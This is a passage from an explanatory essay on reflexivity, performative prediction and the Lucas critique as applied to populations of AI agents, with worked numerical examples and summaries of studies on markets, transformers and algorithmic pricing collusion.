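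The general argument requires that the outcome stay within limits and respond to the forecast without jumps. A vote share lies between 0% and 100%, so it cannot be below a forecast of 0% or above a forecast of 100%. If it changes without jumps as the forecast rises from 0% to 100%, it must therefore equal the forecast somewhere along the way. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which both papers used, extends this to forecasts of many quantities at once. If there are jumps, the argument can fail. For example, if the candidate gets 58% when the forecast is 55% or less and 52% when it is higher, no single forecast comes true.

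The theorem shows that a self-fulfilling forecast exists, but not that there is only one. Suppose voters like to back a winner, so each point above 50 in the forecast adds two points to the vote and each point below 50 takes two away, but committed voters keep the result between 30 and 70. Forecasts of 30, 50 and 70 would all come true. The pollster cannot use past votes to work out which of these is correct, because the choice of forecast decides the election.

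The theorem also does not show that a forecaster can reach the right number by trial and error. Grunberg and Modigliani (1965), in *Reflexive Prediction*, corrected a philosopher who had read it that way. If each point of forecast lowers the candidate's result by 1.5 points instead of 0.5, the self-fulfilling forecast is 54. But a pollster who starts at 60 and always publishes the last result as the next forecast will publish 45, then 67.5, then about 34, and so on in ever wider swings.

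The pollster also has to know how voters react. If every past forecast had been 50, the records would show votes of 60 and contain no information about the 0.5. The same problem arises in Lucas's argument when a central bank has only ever followed one rule. Palacio-Vera's main reservation about the 1954 result, in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* (2023), is that the forecaster must know every relationship in the model, including how far people will believe the forecast. If half the voters in the first example ignored the polls, each extra point in the forecast would lower the vote by 0.25 points and the self-fulfilling forecast would be 58, so publishing 56.7 would produce a vote of 58.3. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, also found that when the economy is uncertain, a statistically correct public forecast may not exist unless it uses only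 a very narrow class of data, even if the economy is otherwise well behaved.

Machine-learning researchers study the same problem under the name performative prediction, in which the data depend on the predictor in use. In *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, Perdomo (2025) proves that a forecaster who may choose at random can learn to make predictions that are right on average, without knowing the reaction in advance and even if the reaction has jumps. In the example with the jump at 55, tossing a coin to choose between 55 and slightly above 55 would lead to votes of 58 or 52, which average 55.

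Perdomo also shows that such forecasts can explain none of the variation in outcomes, even when a different predictor would have made the outcomes easier to predict. The method requires publishing forecasts and observing the results, so it cannot work with only records from before the first forecast.

### Feedback in laboratory markets

The economist Cars Hommes and his colleagues in Amsterdam have run experiments in which people's forecasts determine the price they are trying to forecast. In one of them, groups of six people forecast a price for fifty rounds and earned more the closer they came. A computer set each price from the group's average forecast, plus a small random disturbance. Some groups faced the rule

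price = 20/21 × (123 − average forecast),

which resembles a market where farmers who expect a high price grow more and so push the price down. Others faced

price = 20/21 × (average forecast + 3),

which resembles a market where investors who expect a high price buy and so push it up. In both markets, 60 is the only price at which the average forecast is exactly right, apart from the disturbance.

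Prices in the farmers' market soon settled near 60. In the investors' market they typically moved in slow waves and could stay away from 60 for many rounds. The pricing rules may explain the difference. If everyone forecasts 50, the farmers' price comes out at 69.5, and an error of almost 20 points is hard to ignore. The investors' price comes out at 50.5, so the investors see an error of only half a point even though their forecast is ten points away from 60.

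The experimenters say the investors' market has positive feedback because higher forecasts raise the price. Soros uses the term for loops that drive beliefs and facts apart, but in this market forecasts and prices stay close together, both far from 60. The result still supports his doubt that markets must settle, and it shows that small forecast errors don't prove that a market has settled. *Reflexivity, complexity, and the nature of social science* (Beinhocker, 2013) also cites Hommes as showing that people follow trends in some circumstances and expect a return to the average in others. But the experimenters chose 20/21, which is close to the value of 1 at which any forecast would confirm itself. With 2/3 and the same correct price of 60, a forecast of 50 would produce a price of 53.3, and the investors would have more reason to change their forecasts. The experiment cannot show which figure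 describes a real market.

### How much trading sets off more trading?

Filimonov and Sornette (2012), in *Quantifying reflexivity in financial markets*, tried to measure reflexivity in a real market. They fitted a Hawkes model to 24.3 million price changes, from January 1998 to August 2010, in a heavily traded futures contract on the S&P 500 index of American shares. In a Hawkes model, events arrive at some background rate and each event temporarily makes others more likely, as an earthquake makes aftershocks more likely. They treated the background events as the effect of outside news and the events they triggered as the market's response to itself.

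The model's main quantity is the branching ratio n, the average number of price changes that one price change directly sets off. If n is 0.7, one change caused by news sets off 0.7 others on average, which set off 0.49 more, and so on, for a total of about 2.33. Earlier changes therefore set off 2.33 of every 3.33 changes, or 70%, so n is also the share of price changes that the market generates itself. Filimonov and Sornette estimated that outside news accounted for 70% of price changes in 1998 but less than 30% from 2007 onwards.

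In 2013, the physicist Jean-Philippe Bouchaud, with Stephen Hardiman and Nicolas Bercot, disputed the rise. Filimonov and Sornette had used windows of 10 to 30 minutes and assumed that the effect of each price change fades quickly. Hardiman and his colleagues analysed the same contract but allowed the effect to fade slowly, over periods of up to days. They found a branching ratio close to 1 throughout, as high in 1998 as in 2011. They also found that reactions had become faster, which would put more of the aftershocks inside a short window and could make them seem to have grown in number.

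Filimonov and Sornette replied that the method can find aftershocks where there are none. In a Hawkes model with a constant background rate, the variance of the number of events in a long window is the mean divided by (1 − n)², where n is the branching ratio. Suppose news arrives independently and there are no aftershocks, but half the windows are quiet, with 50 events on average, and half are busy, with 150. The mean is 100 and the variance is 2,600. An analyst who assumed a constant rate would calculate a branching ratio of 0.8 when the true value is 0, so a change of regime would look like reflexivity. Filimonov and Sornette's own estimates also assume a constant background rate, but only within short windows, which reduces the problem without removing it.

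Even an undisputed branching ratio would measure only part of what Soros meant. One price change may follow another because traders copy each other or because a single trader has split a large order into pieces, and the model counts both as the market responding to itself. The model also covers seconds and minutes, while Soros's booms last years and change the earnings or loans that prices are supposed to reflect.

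### Telling language models about reflexivity

In *Reflexivity as Prompt*, Park (2026) tested whether knowing the theory of reflexivity helps a forecaster. Three language models, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro, forecast whether the S&P 500 would rise or fall in the next month, for 72 months around the dot-com bubble (1996–2001) and 72 around the financial crisis (2004–2009). Park removed the dates and rescaled the prices so that the models could not easily recall the outcomes. All the prompts described the stages of a boom and bust. Some also included company earnings, and the fullest explained reflexivity and how it works at each stage. The table gives the percentage of the 144 months in which each model got the direction right.

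| Model | Months of history shown | Prices only | With earnings | With earnings and full theory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 60 | 52.8 | 52.8 | 59.0 |
| GPT-5 | 36 | 54.9 | 54.2 | 50.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60 | 56.2 | 52.8 | 52.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 36 | 56.2 | 56.2 | 56.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60 | 54.9 | 57.6 | 59.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 36 | 54.9 | 55.6 | 56.9 |

Park concludes that the theory can help, but that the benefit depends on the model, the episode and the length of the history. One proposed explanation is that the theory makes a model expect a crash too early during a long boom. But the largest gain from adding the theory, GPT-5's with 60 months of history, was nine more correct months out of 144. Each of these percentages has a standard error of about four points, and the paper reports no test of whether the differences could be due to chance.

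Park also calculated the return, relative to risk, of an investor who followed the forecasts. Holding shares throughout scored 0.35 over the two periods, and the models beat that in only five of 24 combinations. In any case, the test concerns Soros's theory as a description of past markets. The models' forecasts could not affect past prices, so the experiment did not include any feedback from forecast to outcome.

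### Is reflexivity vague, or already part of economics?

Soros partly accepts the complaint that he is stating the obvious. He credits earlier writers, including Frank Knight, John Maynard Keynes and the sociologist Robert Merton, who wrote about self-fulfilling prophecies. But he overstates the neglect when he says his ideas deserve attention because economists have ignored them. Rational-expectations models already let beliefs affect the outcomes they concern, and Farmer, as well as Lubik and Surico, worked with economies in which several paths are consistent with people's expectations.

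Beinhocker answers that these models leave out the limits on what people can know. He also defines a reflexive system more exactly. Its agents have goals, perceive their surroundings, act on them, and connect perception to action through an internal model of how the world works. A thermostat does roughly this as well, so he adds two conditions. The agents must revise their internal models in response to what happens, and these revisions may change a model's structure as well as its numbers. The system must also be complex, with many different agents or with effects out of proportion to their causes.

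The boom-bust theory is harder to defend against the charge of vagueness. It allows a boom to stop at any stage and does not predict when one will turn, so few outcomes would count against it. Soros concedes that it is pseudo-scientific by Popper's standards, and says the same of the orthodox theory. His evidence is his own record, which was good in public markets but not in private companies. One investor's record is weak support, because luck or judgement could also explain it. Skidelsky supposes that Soros acted on instinct and worked out the reasons afterwards.

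Beinhocker's condition about internal models supports a more definite claim. In the Phillips curve example, the economist could extrapolate from past regimes to 6% inflation only because people in each regime formed their expectations in the same way. If people who had expected inflation to return to its average began to expect its trend to continue, the economist could not use the earlier records to predict that switch.

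## Why would the argument apply to populations of AI agents?

Machine learning developers usually assume that a model will be used on data from the same source as its training data, and that using the model won't change that source. This is much like the forecasters' assumption of a fixed θ. According to *Performative Prediction* (2023), a survey of research on predictions that affect their own outcomes, the standard theory treats this source as "impervious to any model's predictions". But a traffic app can change the traffic it predicts, because if it tells enough drivers that a road will be clear, they fill it.

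Lending has the same problem. In an example from *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022), a lender replaces its model with one that predicts less risk and recommends more low-interest loans. Some people who used to look risky can then repay. Suppose applicants of a certain kind default 20% of the time when they pay 15% interest and 10% of the time when they pay 6%. If the lender has always charged them 15%, its records contain only the 20% default rate. Perdomo considers this problem central to the Lucas critique. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) warns that modelling change over time does not solve it, because the models Lucas criticized already did that.

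In the loan example a lender acts on the forecast and people respond to it. AI agents can fill both roles.

### An AI in the economist's place

Daníelsson, Macrae and Uthemann (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk*, applied the critique to an AI that a financial authority might use to prevent crises. In Lucas's account, an economist estimates how people respond and a government acts on the estimate. The AI would do both, inferring from past data how banks and funds respond and then using those inferences to steer them. Daníelsson and colleagues argue that these responses depend on the conditions in which the data arose and can break down once the AI tries to exploit them for control.

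Suppose the AI finds that banks with plenty of capital, the owners' money that absorbs losses, rarely fail, so it requires every bank to report more capital. A bank can comply by raising money from its owners or by finding a way to count more of what it already has. Daníelsson and Uthemann (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and financial crises*, note that some of the banks with the highest apparent capital before the 2008 crisis failed because that capital turned out to be illusory or insufficient. Once the authority treats banks according to their reported capital, a bank has a reason to raise the figure even if doing so makes it no safer.

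The authority cannot observe what banks believe about its intentions. It sees their trades and the resulting prices, which show how banks reacted to past measures. A new measure may change banks' beliefs and therefore their reactions. If no authority has ever tried a measure, there are no data on its effects, and Daníelsson and colleagues conclude that current AI cannot predict them. The AI would need a structural model that links measures to responses, and people would have to supply much of the theory.

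*On the use of artificial intelligence in financial regulations* (Daníelsson and Uthemann, 2023) is more optimistic about routine supervision, such as detecting fraud or limiting a bank's daily trading losses, because such work offers ample data, mostly fixed rules and mistakes that do little damage. Fraudsters adapt too, so the critique also applies to routine work. But when a fraud model becomes outdated, its errors soon provide new data, and its owner can retrain it before the losses grow large.

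There are few systemic financial crises to learn from. A typical member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, has one in one year out of 43. Scarcity is a different problem from the one Lucas described, since enough crises would solve it. Daníelsson and colleagues connect the two problems by arguing that the authorities and firms change what they do after each crisis, so the next one takes place in a new regime. A longer record would then add more regimes, with only one crisis observed in each.

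Daníelsson and Uthemann consider a neural network, the kind of model behind current AI, a particularly powerful reduced-form model. It reliably predicts a policy's effects only if its training data include experiments with that policy. Daníelsson (2025) calls it a "super VAR" in the December slides *AI and financial stability*. A VAR, or vector autoregression, is a set of equations that forecasts several quantities from their own and each other's past values. The comparison is fair for a network that has only learned to predict from records. It fits less well if the training also included the results of the network's own actions, because the network then has some experiments to learn from.

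The later papers also consider what happens when private firms use AI. When a shock hits, each firm must decide whether to hold its assets or sell them, and the first to sell gets the best price. AI engines that learn from each other's trades may all hold, which absorbs the shock, or all sell, which can cause a crisis in minutes or hours rather than days or weeks. Daníelsson and Uthemann (2025), in *How central banks can meet the financial stability challenges*, therefore expect smaller everyday fluctuations and more extreme events. They warn that an authority may see the calmer markets and conclude that AI is simply stabilising. Its data would be accurate but would not show how the AI engines behave in a crisis.

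No notable crisis of this kind has happened yet. Daníelsson and Uthemann argue by analogy with simpler trading programs, which they hold responsible for the stock market crash of October 1987 and several brief crashes since. They still leave open whether AI will raise or lower the risk of a crisis in the version of their article that the *Journal of Financial Stability* published in July 2025. They give good reasons why firms would respond to an authority's AI, but they don't measure how strongly.

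### The ordering agent

A small example can show how large the error might be. A chain of shops uses an AI agent to order packaging, and its suppliers use AI agents to set prices. Every morning a public index reports how demand is running. Call it z, where 0 means a normal day and 10 a very busy one. The purchasing agent then orders

x = λz + η

units more than the normal quantity, or fewer if x is negative. The number λ is the agent's rule, which its operator can change, and it plays the same part as λ in Lucas's argument. The term η covers whatever outsiders cannot foresee, such as a damaged pallet. It averages zero, has nothing to do with z and has the same variance as z.

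The selling agents post their price before the order arrives. They see z and have learned λ from past orders, so they expect an order of λz. Each extra unit they expect to supply raises the price by 50 cents:

price = 10 + 0.5 × (expected x) = 10 + 0.5λz.

An analyst who has only the prices and the orders fits a line through them. The slope of that line is the covariance of price and orders, which measures how far they move together, divided by the variance of orders. If v is the variance of z, and therefore also of η, the covariance is 0.5λ × λ × v and the variance of orders is λ²v + v. The v cancels, which leaves

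slope = 0.5λ² / (λ² + 1).

| Purchasing agent's λ | Part of an unusual order that sellers foresee, on average | Slope of price on orders |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 4% | 0.02 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.25 |
| 2 | 80% | 0.40 |

The sellers' 0.5 is the same in every row, but the slope differs because sellers can only charge for what they foresee. At λ = 1 an order is as likely to be unusual because of η as because of the index, so on average sellers foresee half of an unusual order and the slope is half of 0.5. Lucas's sellers faced a similar problem when they had to guess how much of a price rise came from demand for their own product. The slope is a reduced-form relationship and the 0.5 is a structural parameter. Price and order records alone don't separate the 0.5 from λ, but an analyst who also has the index can do better.

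Suppose the data come from λ = 1, and the operator asks how 10 extra units would change the price. The question has three answers.

| What is meant by 10 extra units | Change in price | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The agent adds them once, as a surprise | 0 | The sellers have already posted the price |
| The analyst reads the effect off the historical line | +2.50 | On past days with such orders, sellers had foreseen half of the extra units on average |
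| The agent adds them every day, and sellers know it | +5.00 | The sellers expect all 10 |

In the past data, the price was $2.50 higher on average on days when the order was 10 units above normal. But neither of the two actions in the table would raise the price by $2.50. If the operator made the extra 10 units permanent, the price would rise by twice that much.

Randomising single orders gives the estimate of 0. Suppose the operator tosses a coin each day after the sellers have posted their price, and orders 10 extra units if it comes up heads. The average price is the same for heads and tails, so the trial shows no effect, which is correct for orders the sellers don't expect. But if the trial runs for months, the sellers learn that orders are 5 units higher on average and charge $2.50 more per unit, on heads days and tails days alike. The trial still shows no effect, although the operator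 now pays more for every unit. The refund example had the same problem with customers, because a trial compares two groups and misses anything that changes for both.

A surprise also stops being one if the agent repeats it, as *Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics* acknowledges. How soon the sellers notice depends on the size of the surprise relative to the noise. If η is typically about 4 units in either direction, 10 extra units stand out on the first day. With one extra unit a day, the sellers would need about 64 days to distinguish the change from chance by the usual standard, and the price would hardly move until then. This supports Leeper and Zha's argument about modest departures, but the operator also gains little from a departure that small.

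### While the sellers are still learning

All of these answers assume that sellers know the rule. Suppose the operator raises λ from 1 to 2 without announcing it. For a while the sellers act on an old estimate of λ, m, and post a price of 10 + 0.5mz. The slope in the data is 0.5mλ/(λ² + 1), which depends on what the sellers believe as well as on what the agent does.

*Mean Field Games without Rational Expectations* (2025) discusses this problem for models in which a large number of agents each respond to the behaviour of the whole population. If the modeller specifies the agents' beliefs from outside the model, the model is subject to a version of the Lucas critique. The paper proposes modelling how the agents learn, for example by having them fit a line to past data and update it as new data arrive. If our sellers do this with all their records, including 100 days from before the change,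 the slope develops as follows.

| Days since the change | Sellers' estimate of λ | Slope around that date |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 0.20 |
| 25 | 1.2 | 0.24 |
| 100 | 1.5 | 0.30 |
| 300 | 1.75 | 0.35 |
| Many years | 2.0 | 0.40 |

The slope was 0.25 before the change and will end at 0.40, but it first falls to 0.20 because the agent now responds more strongly to the index while the sellers still charge as if it did not. An analyst who checked in the first week would conclude that a more responsive buyer has less effect on prices. After about 33 days the slope is back at 0.25, and an analyst who checked then would find no change, although the purchasing rule has doubled in strength and the sellers' estimate has risen by a quarter.

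Sellers who discarded their old records would learn much faster. With 25 days of new data they would estimate λ at about 2, with a typical error of 0.2. If the operator published the new rule and the sellers believed it, the slope would be 0.40 from the first day. The analyst cannot tell from the records before the change which of these will happen, because sellers who keep all their data and sellers who discard most of it would both have estimated λ at about 1.

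### When does adaptation defeat the agent?

The sellers raise prices when they expect larger orders, so the operator may do worse than its records predicted. Trivedi and colleagues describe the general problem. Standard methods for training an agent assume that each action in a given situation has fixed rewards and fixed chances of leading to each next situation, whatever rule the agent follows. Once developers deploy the agent, other people and programs observe it and respond, so those chances can change. For example, the price on a day with z = 10 is $15 when λ is 1 and $20 when λ is 2, because the sellers respond to the operator's rule.

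Endogenous non-stationarity means that an agent's own rule changes the world's dynamics or rewards through the responses of others. Seasons and fashions also make old data outdated, but they change regardless of what the agent does. Trivedi and colleagues define the train-test-deploy gap as the agent's performance under the old conditions minus its performance after deployment.

To calculate the gap, suppose each extra unit is worth 10 + z dollars to the chain, so packaging is worth more on busy days, and that z also typically varies by about 4. The operator considers different values of λ and calculates the profit from each by assuming that sellers will always expect λ = 1, as they did in the records. The table compares this profit with the profit after the sellers have learned the new rule. Both are average daily profits, in dollars, from departing from the normal order.

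| λ | Profit predicted from the records | Profit after sellers adapt | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 | 6 | −2 |
| 1 | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| 1.1 | 8.80 | 7.92 | 0.88 |
| 2 | 16 | 0 | 16 |
| 3 | 24 | −24 | 48 |

An operator who trusted the records would raise λ as far as possible, and would lose money from λ = 2 upwards. Trivedi and colleagues call a rule self-undermining when a change that improves its performance on old data worsens its performance in use. The purchasing rule meets that definition above λ = 1 but not below it, where a more responsive agent does better both on old data and in use. At λ = 0.5 the agent does better than predicted from its records, because the sellers come to expect smaller swings in its orders.

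The appendix to their paper states a proposition about when self-undermining must occur. It assumes that others respond in the way that is best for them, that their responses change smoothly with the agent's rule, that the agent gains if they don't adapt, and that their adaptation harms the agent. If the adaptation is also strong enough, the harm outweighs the gain. The conclusion follows almost at once from these assumptions, and the paper only sketches a proof. The difficult question is whether real responses are that harmful and that strong. In the packaging market, a small increase in λ from 1 gains the operator $8 per unit of λ at the old prices and loses $8 through the sellers' response. The loss exceeds the gain only when λ is above 1.

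Adaptation by others can also help the agent. If suppliers who foresaw a large order could schedule a long production run and charge less per unit, the operator would want them to learn the agent's rule. The appendix excludes this case by assumption, but its conclusion that test performance does not predict performance in use is general. That conclusion fails for small changes, since the records are wrong by only about a tenth in the row for λ = 1.1. The proposition is best read as describing a danger for agents that depart far from past practice in ways that harm the others who adapt.

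Trivedi and colleagues distinguish three ways that others adapt. People change their habits and skills, institutions revise their rules, and other algorithms retrain. In the packaging market, shop managers might stop counting stock because the agent does it, the suppliers' trade association might change its contract terms, and the selling agents relearn λ. Trivedi and colleagues cite earlier studies of each kind of adaptation. People who regularly use satellite navigation form weaker mental maps, insurers and drivers adjust to each other once premiums depend on monitored driving, and independent pricing algorithms learn to keep prices above the competitive level.

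Most of the examples are evidence that somebody adapts, but they seldom show that a prediction made from earlier data then failed, or by how much. One suggests that adaptation can be slow. Trading programs compete to exploit price differences between cryptocurrency exchanges, but a study cited by Trivedi and colleagues found large differences that often lasted for days. Trivedi and colleagues don't claim to have measured the gap between prediction and outcome. Experiments come closer to measuring it. In *DSGE as a Structured World Model*, for instance, reduced-form learners trained under one policy rule failed when the rule changed.

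They also answer the objection that a capable AI could predict how others will adapt. A large deployment creates new situations, other agents may respond to the prediction itself, and the possible combinations of behaviour become too numerous to model. These are good arguments against a claim to predict everything, but the operator of the purchasing agent only needs to predict the sellers' estimate of λ. That one number summarises all the adaptation that affects the price it pays, however many sellers there are. It is uncertain whether real markets allow such a summary, and the answer probably varies between markets.

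### Are AI agents harder or easier to predict than people?

AI agents can adapt faster than the households and firms Lucas wrote about. If the selling agents recalculate their estimates every night and the operator edits the purchasing instructions every month, an analyst may never have enough data from one regime to estimate its slope.

Changes to AI agents are also easy to miss. When a firm hires a new purchasing manager, its suppliers usually hear about it, but a developer can replace a model overnight without telling anyone. *The opposing informational effects of AI trading* (2026) warns that the precision of a simulated market may look nearly constant while the individual traders' forecasting rules keep changing. To check for this, the study refitted each trading model four more times on new data after twelve rounds of updating, holding fixed the market the models learned from. The slope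 of 0.25 on day 33 in the packaging market concealed a change in the same way. Daníelsson suggests that financial authorities should collect reports on which models firms use and on major updates to them, which would at least show when the breaks occurred.

Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose 100 sellers each estimate λ from their own 25 days of data, with a typical error of 0.2. If their errors are independent, the average of their estimates is off by only about 0.02. If they all use one vendor's estimate, the average is off by 0.2, and the market price reflects the whole error. An update from the vendor would also change all 100 sellers' rules at once. Daníelsson and Uthemann expect such uniformity in finance because only the largest firms can afford to build their own engines and the rest will buy from a few vendors. They think a shared view of risk will lead even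 firms with different aims, such as pension funds and hedge funds, to similar decisions. Neither they nor Trivedi and colleagues measure how similarly the agents now in use behave, and different instructions and memories could make copies of one model act differently.

AI agents' ability to read published rules can make the effects of a rule easier or harder to predict. A selling agent built on a language model could read the chain's purchasing policy and apply λ = 2 the same morning, without the awkward period of learning. This is the case in which Lucas thought economists had some hope of forecasting a new rule's effects. Daníelsson and Uthemann suggest that central banks could rely on this ability. If a central bank commits to stepping in whenever prices fall by a stated amount, AI engines that know this will not coordinate on strategies that are profitable only if prices fall further.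 But Daníelsson and colleagues warned that an AI with fixed, explicit objectives gives others clear trigger points to exploit, and that opponents can work out its objectives by dealing with it repeatedly.

An agent that can read a rule may not use it. In *When Machines Meet Each Other* (2025), language-model agents had to form expectations in a setting where the best choice depends on what others choose. They based their forecasts on the history they were shown instead of working out a forecast consistent with everyone's choices. They agreed more closely when the history was richer, and were volatile and biased when it was short. Agents like these resemble Hendry's forecasters, who use rules of thumb. If the selling agents had seen a long record of orders at λ = 1, they might keep charging prices that suit λ = 1 after the operator had published λ = 2, and the old slope would mislead in a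 different way from the one Lucas described.

*Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents* (2023) argues that simulations built from language models are less exposed to the Lucas critique than older simulations, because the models can reason about a changed environment while older simulated agents follow fixed rules. This claim concerns language models used as stand-ins for people inside a simulation, so it does not count against applying the critique to AI agents themselves. If agents reason flexibly about a new rule, a simulation that contains them can include their response, but a slope estimated from their past behaviour becomes less reliable.

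AI agents do have one clear advantage for the analyst, because their owners can log what they do and run them again. *LLM Economist* (2025) simulates a population of up to 100 language-model agents and a planner that sets their taxes, and it logs every action so that outsiders can audit them. Nobody can rerun last year with real taxpayers and a different tax rate. The owner of a selling agent can load the version that ran on 1 March, with the memory it had then, tell it that λ is now 2, and read off its price for a day with z = 10. If it answers $20 instead of $15, the owner has learned in an afternoon about a change that would have taken months to show up in market data.

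Daníelsson and Uthemann propose something similar for finance. An authority's AI would query private AI engines about how they would respond to a shock or a new rule, add up the responses, send the total back, and repeat until the responses stopped changing. The repetition is needed because each engine's best response depends on what the others do. Rerunning a single agent doesn't capture this, because it holds the rest of the market fixed.

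In their 2024 article, Daníelsson and Uthemann concede that this arrangement would also fail the Lucas critique. Once firms know that their answers guide policy, they have a reason to shape them. A firm might falsely report that a crisis will follow unless the authority intervenes. The authority could make this harder by putting the same question to several firms or by varying the question. Even an honest answer covers only the version of the agent that gave it. If the selling agent's developer retrains it in April, the $20 price the March copy gave may no longer be what the chain would pay.

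## Do estimated relationships fail when AI systems and their developers adapt?

The packaging market is invented, so the size of its errors depends on the numbers chosen for it. Researchers have also run experiments that change a rule, a trading partner or a published formula and then measure how far off the old relationship's predictions are. The old relationship fails completely in some of these experiments and still predicts well in others.

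### Predictors trained under one rule

An experimenter can easily test a machine-learning predictor by training it on data from one policy rule and trying it on data from another. *DSGE as a Structured World Model*, a 2026 preprint by Wenli Xu, does this in eight simulated economies. The households and firms plan ahead and know the policy rule, and a computer calculates how they behave under it. The predictor receives the current state of the economy and next quarter's shocks, and forecasts every variable for that quarter. Because it is given the shocks, any error comes from a mistaken account of how the economy moves, not from unforeseeable events.

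Xu expressed the errors relative to how much each variable usually varies. In the main test economy, errors were between 0.004 and 0.08 when the policy rule stayed the same and the shocks were of ordinary size. The table gives the errors after Xu changed the rule, for a simple neural network and for a transformer, the kind of network behind language models. Xu trained each network once on data from the old rule alone and once on the same amount of data from a mixture of rules and shock sizes.

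| Change of rule | Simple network, old rule only | Simple network, mixture | Transformer, old rule only | Transformer, mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher and more persistent government spending | 1.18 | 0.06 | 2.91 | 0.30 |
| More generous unemployment benefits | 3.35 | 0.04 | 4.23 | 0.15 |
| A new carbon tax | 4.56 | 0.09 | 6.91 | 0.31 |
| Lower cost of starting a firm | 12.90 | 0.10 | 15.11 | 0.30 |
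| Central bank reacts more strongly to inflation | 0.19 | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.14 |
| Taxes and spending react more strongly to public debt | 0.27 | 0.08 | 0.28 | 0.18 |
| Interest rates also react to the exchange rate | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.18 | 0.18 |

The first four changes move the economy into conditions that the old data did not cover. For example, cutting the cost of starting a firm by 30% raises the number of firms from about 8.7 to about 12.4, and the old data contained no values near 12.4. The last three changes keep the economy closer to its usual average, where the predictors had plenty of data. This fits Hendry's view that shifts in averages are the main cause of forecast failure, and Rudebusch's finding that a stronger response to inflation barely changes forecasting equations.

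However, the small errors in the last three rows may make the predictors look more accurate than they are, because Xu measures the errors relative to how much the variables moved under the old rule. If a stricter central bank reduces inflation's swings to 40% of their former size, an error of 0.2 is half of a typical movement under the new rule.

Training on a mixture of rules cut the large errors by a factor of ten or more, and by a factor of about 670 in the most extreme case, a linear equation in the economy with new firms. But the tested rules came from the range the mixture covered, so these predictors did not have to forecast under rules outside that range. Lucas similarly suggested estimating θ(λ) from several regimes. Xu could generate as many regimes as the test needed, but a real economy has had only a few. Xu acknowledges that the study did not compare the simulated mixture with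 equally varied data from a source that uses no economic theory, so the gain may come from the variety of the data, with the theory only a way to produce it.

Some of the failures are not caused by people responding to policy. When Xu left the rule alone and made the shocks five times larger, the transformer's error in the government-spending economy rose to 3.8, while a linear equation's was 0.25. Xu found the same pattern in a linear version of the European Central Bank's 230-variable model of the euro area, which a simple equation can reproduce. The transformer's error there was 3.5, and the linear equation's was 0.33. Flexible predictors often predict poorly on data unlike their training data. A change of rule can cause both this problem and the one Lucas described, and the benchmark does not separate them.

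These economies, like Rudebusch's, are also built so that the critique holds. The benchmark therefore measures how badly predictors fail if people respond to rules as Lucas assumed, but it can't test whether they do.

### A transformer that was told the rule

The economists Arpit Gupta and Alex Imas report a more hopeful result in *Can a Transformer "Learn" Economic Relationships?* They simulated a standard model of output, inflation and interest rates many times with different settings, trained a transformer on the results, and tested it on new settings. Over 50 periods its forecasts followed the simulated economy closely, although they slightly understated the extreme peaks and falls. A linear equation of the kind Lucas criticised had about ten times the squared error.

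The transformer did less well when Gupta and Imas used it to predict how the economy would respond to a single shock. It usually got the initial direction right and the long-run size roughly right, but its predicted path swung too much and sometimes had the wrong sign in between. They concluded that the new methods weaken the critique in practice but do not eliminate it.

The test was easier than it first appeared because, as Gupta and Imas later noted, the transformer had received the settings of each simulated economy and the shocks that hit it. In the packaging market, this would be like telling the analyst the purchasing agent's λ. When Gupta and Imas then let the transformer observe only the outcomes, it still did better than a Kalman filter, a standard method for estimating hidden quantities from noisy data.

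*Learning the Macroeconomic Language*, a post on the economics blog whymacro, replied that the filter had only one series to learn from, while the transformer had learned from many. It also pointed out that the test settings came from the same distribution as the training settings. According to the post, when Apoorva Lal tried settings further outside that range, both the forecasts and the responses to shocks got worse. This agrees with Xu's results. A transformer trained on central banks that raise interest rates by 1 to 2 points for each point of inflation may predict well at 1.6, but that is little evidence of how it would perform at 4.

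In *Learning the Macroeconomic Language*, Chib and Tan (2025) trained a transformer on a mixture of 90% data simulated from an economic model and 10% actual American data. They tested its forecasts of the approximate levels of seven variables in the next quarter against real outcomes, starting in 2017. As whymacro reads the results, the transformer learned that interest rates near zero tend to stay there, but it confidently forecast extreme deflation just as the largest rise in inflation since the 1980s began. The Lucas critique may not explain this error, since many things besides the policy rule changed during the pandemic. The blog's author thinks we can learn little from either study about what happens when the rules change.

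### Pricing algorithms that meet a new rival

Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn (2022), in *Robust Algorithmic Collusion*, asked whether pricing algorithms that learned to keep prices high without communicating still do so against a rival they did not train with.

Their algorithms used Q-learning, a method in which a program keeps a table of how profitable it expects each action to be in each situation. It usually takes the action with the best entry, sometimes tries a random one, and updates the table with the result. Two sellers each chose from 20 prices and remembered both sellers' last prices, so each seller's table covered 400 situations and had 8,000 entries. The experimenters scored the results with a collusion index, which is 0 when the sellers earn the competitive profit, where neither could gain by changing its own price alone, and 1 when they earn as much as they would if they set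 their prices together.

After about two million rounds of training, pairs of algorithms scored between 0.70 and 0.87 on the index, depending on their costs. When the experimenters forced one algorithm to cut its price, the other cut its price too, and both gradually returned to the high price. The experimenters then took one algorithm from each of two trained pairs and paired them in the same market. Although only the rival had changed, the index fell to about 0 on average and stayed there as long as the algorithms could not update their tables. When the new rival also had different costs, the index fell by 72% on average, and what remained came mostly from sellers with lower costs than their rivals.

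The pairs had reached similar prices, but each had learned its own way of enforcing them. One algorithm might expect a short price war after a price cut, and another a long one. An analyst who had observed one pair would have measured its index correctly, but would have been wrong to treat that index as a property of either algorithm alone.

In one version, however, each algorithm could observe only its own last price, and its index with a new rival was almost the same as in training. In markets with higher costs, that index was high. An algorithm that can't observe its rival can't build its behaviour around that rival's habits. Algorithms that observed both prices could also get back to a fairly high index if they kept learning, but this took so many rounds that Eschenbaum and colleagues doubted a firm could afford it. Their algorithms were simple even for the time, and only two competed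 in each market.

### Mixing language models from different companies

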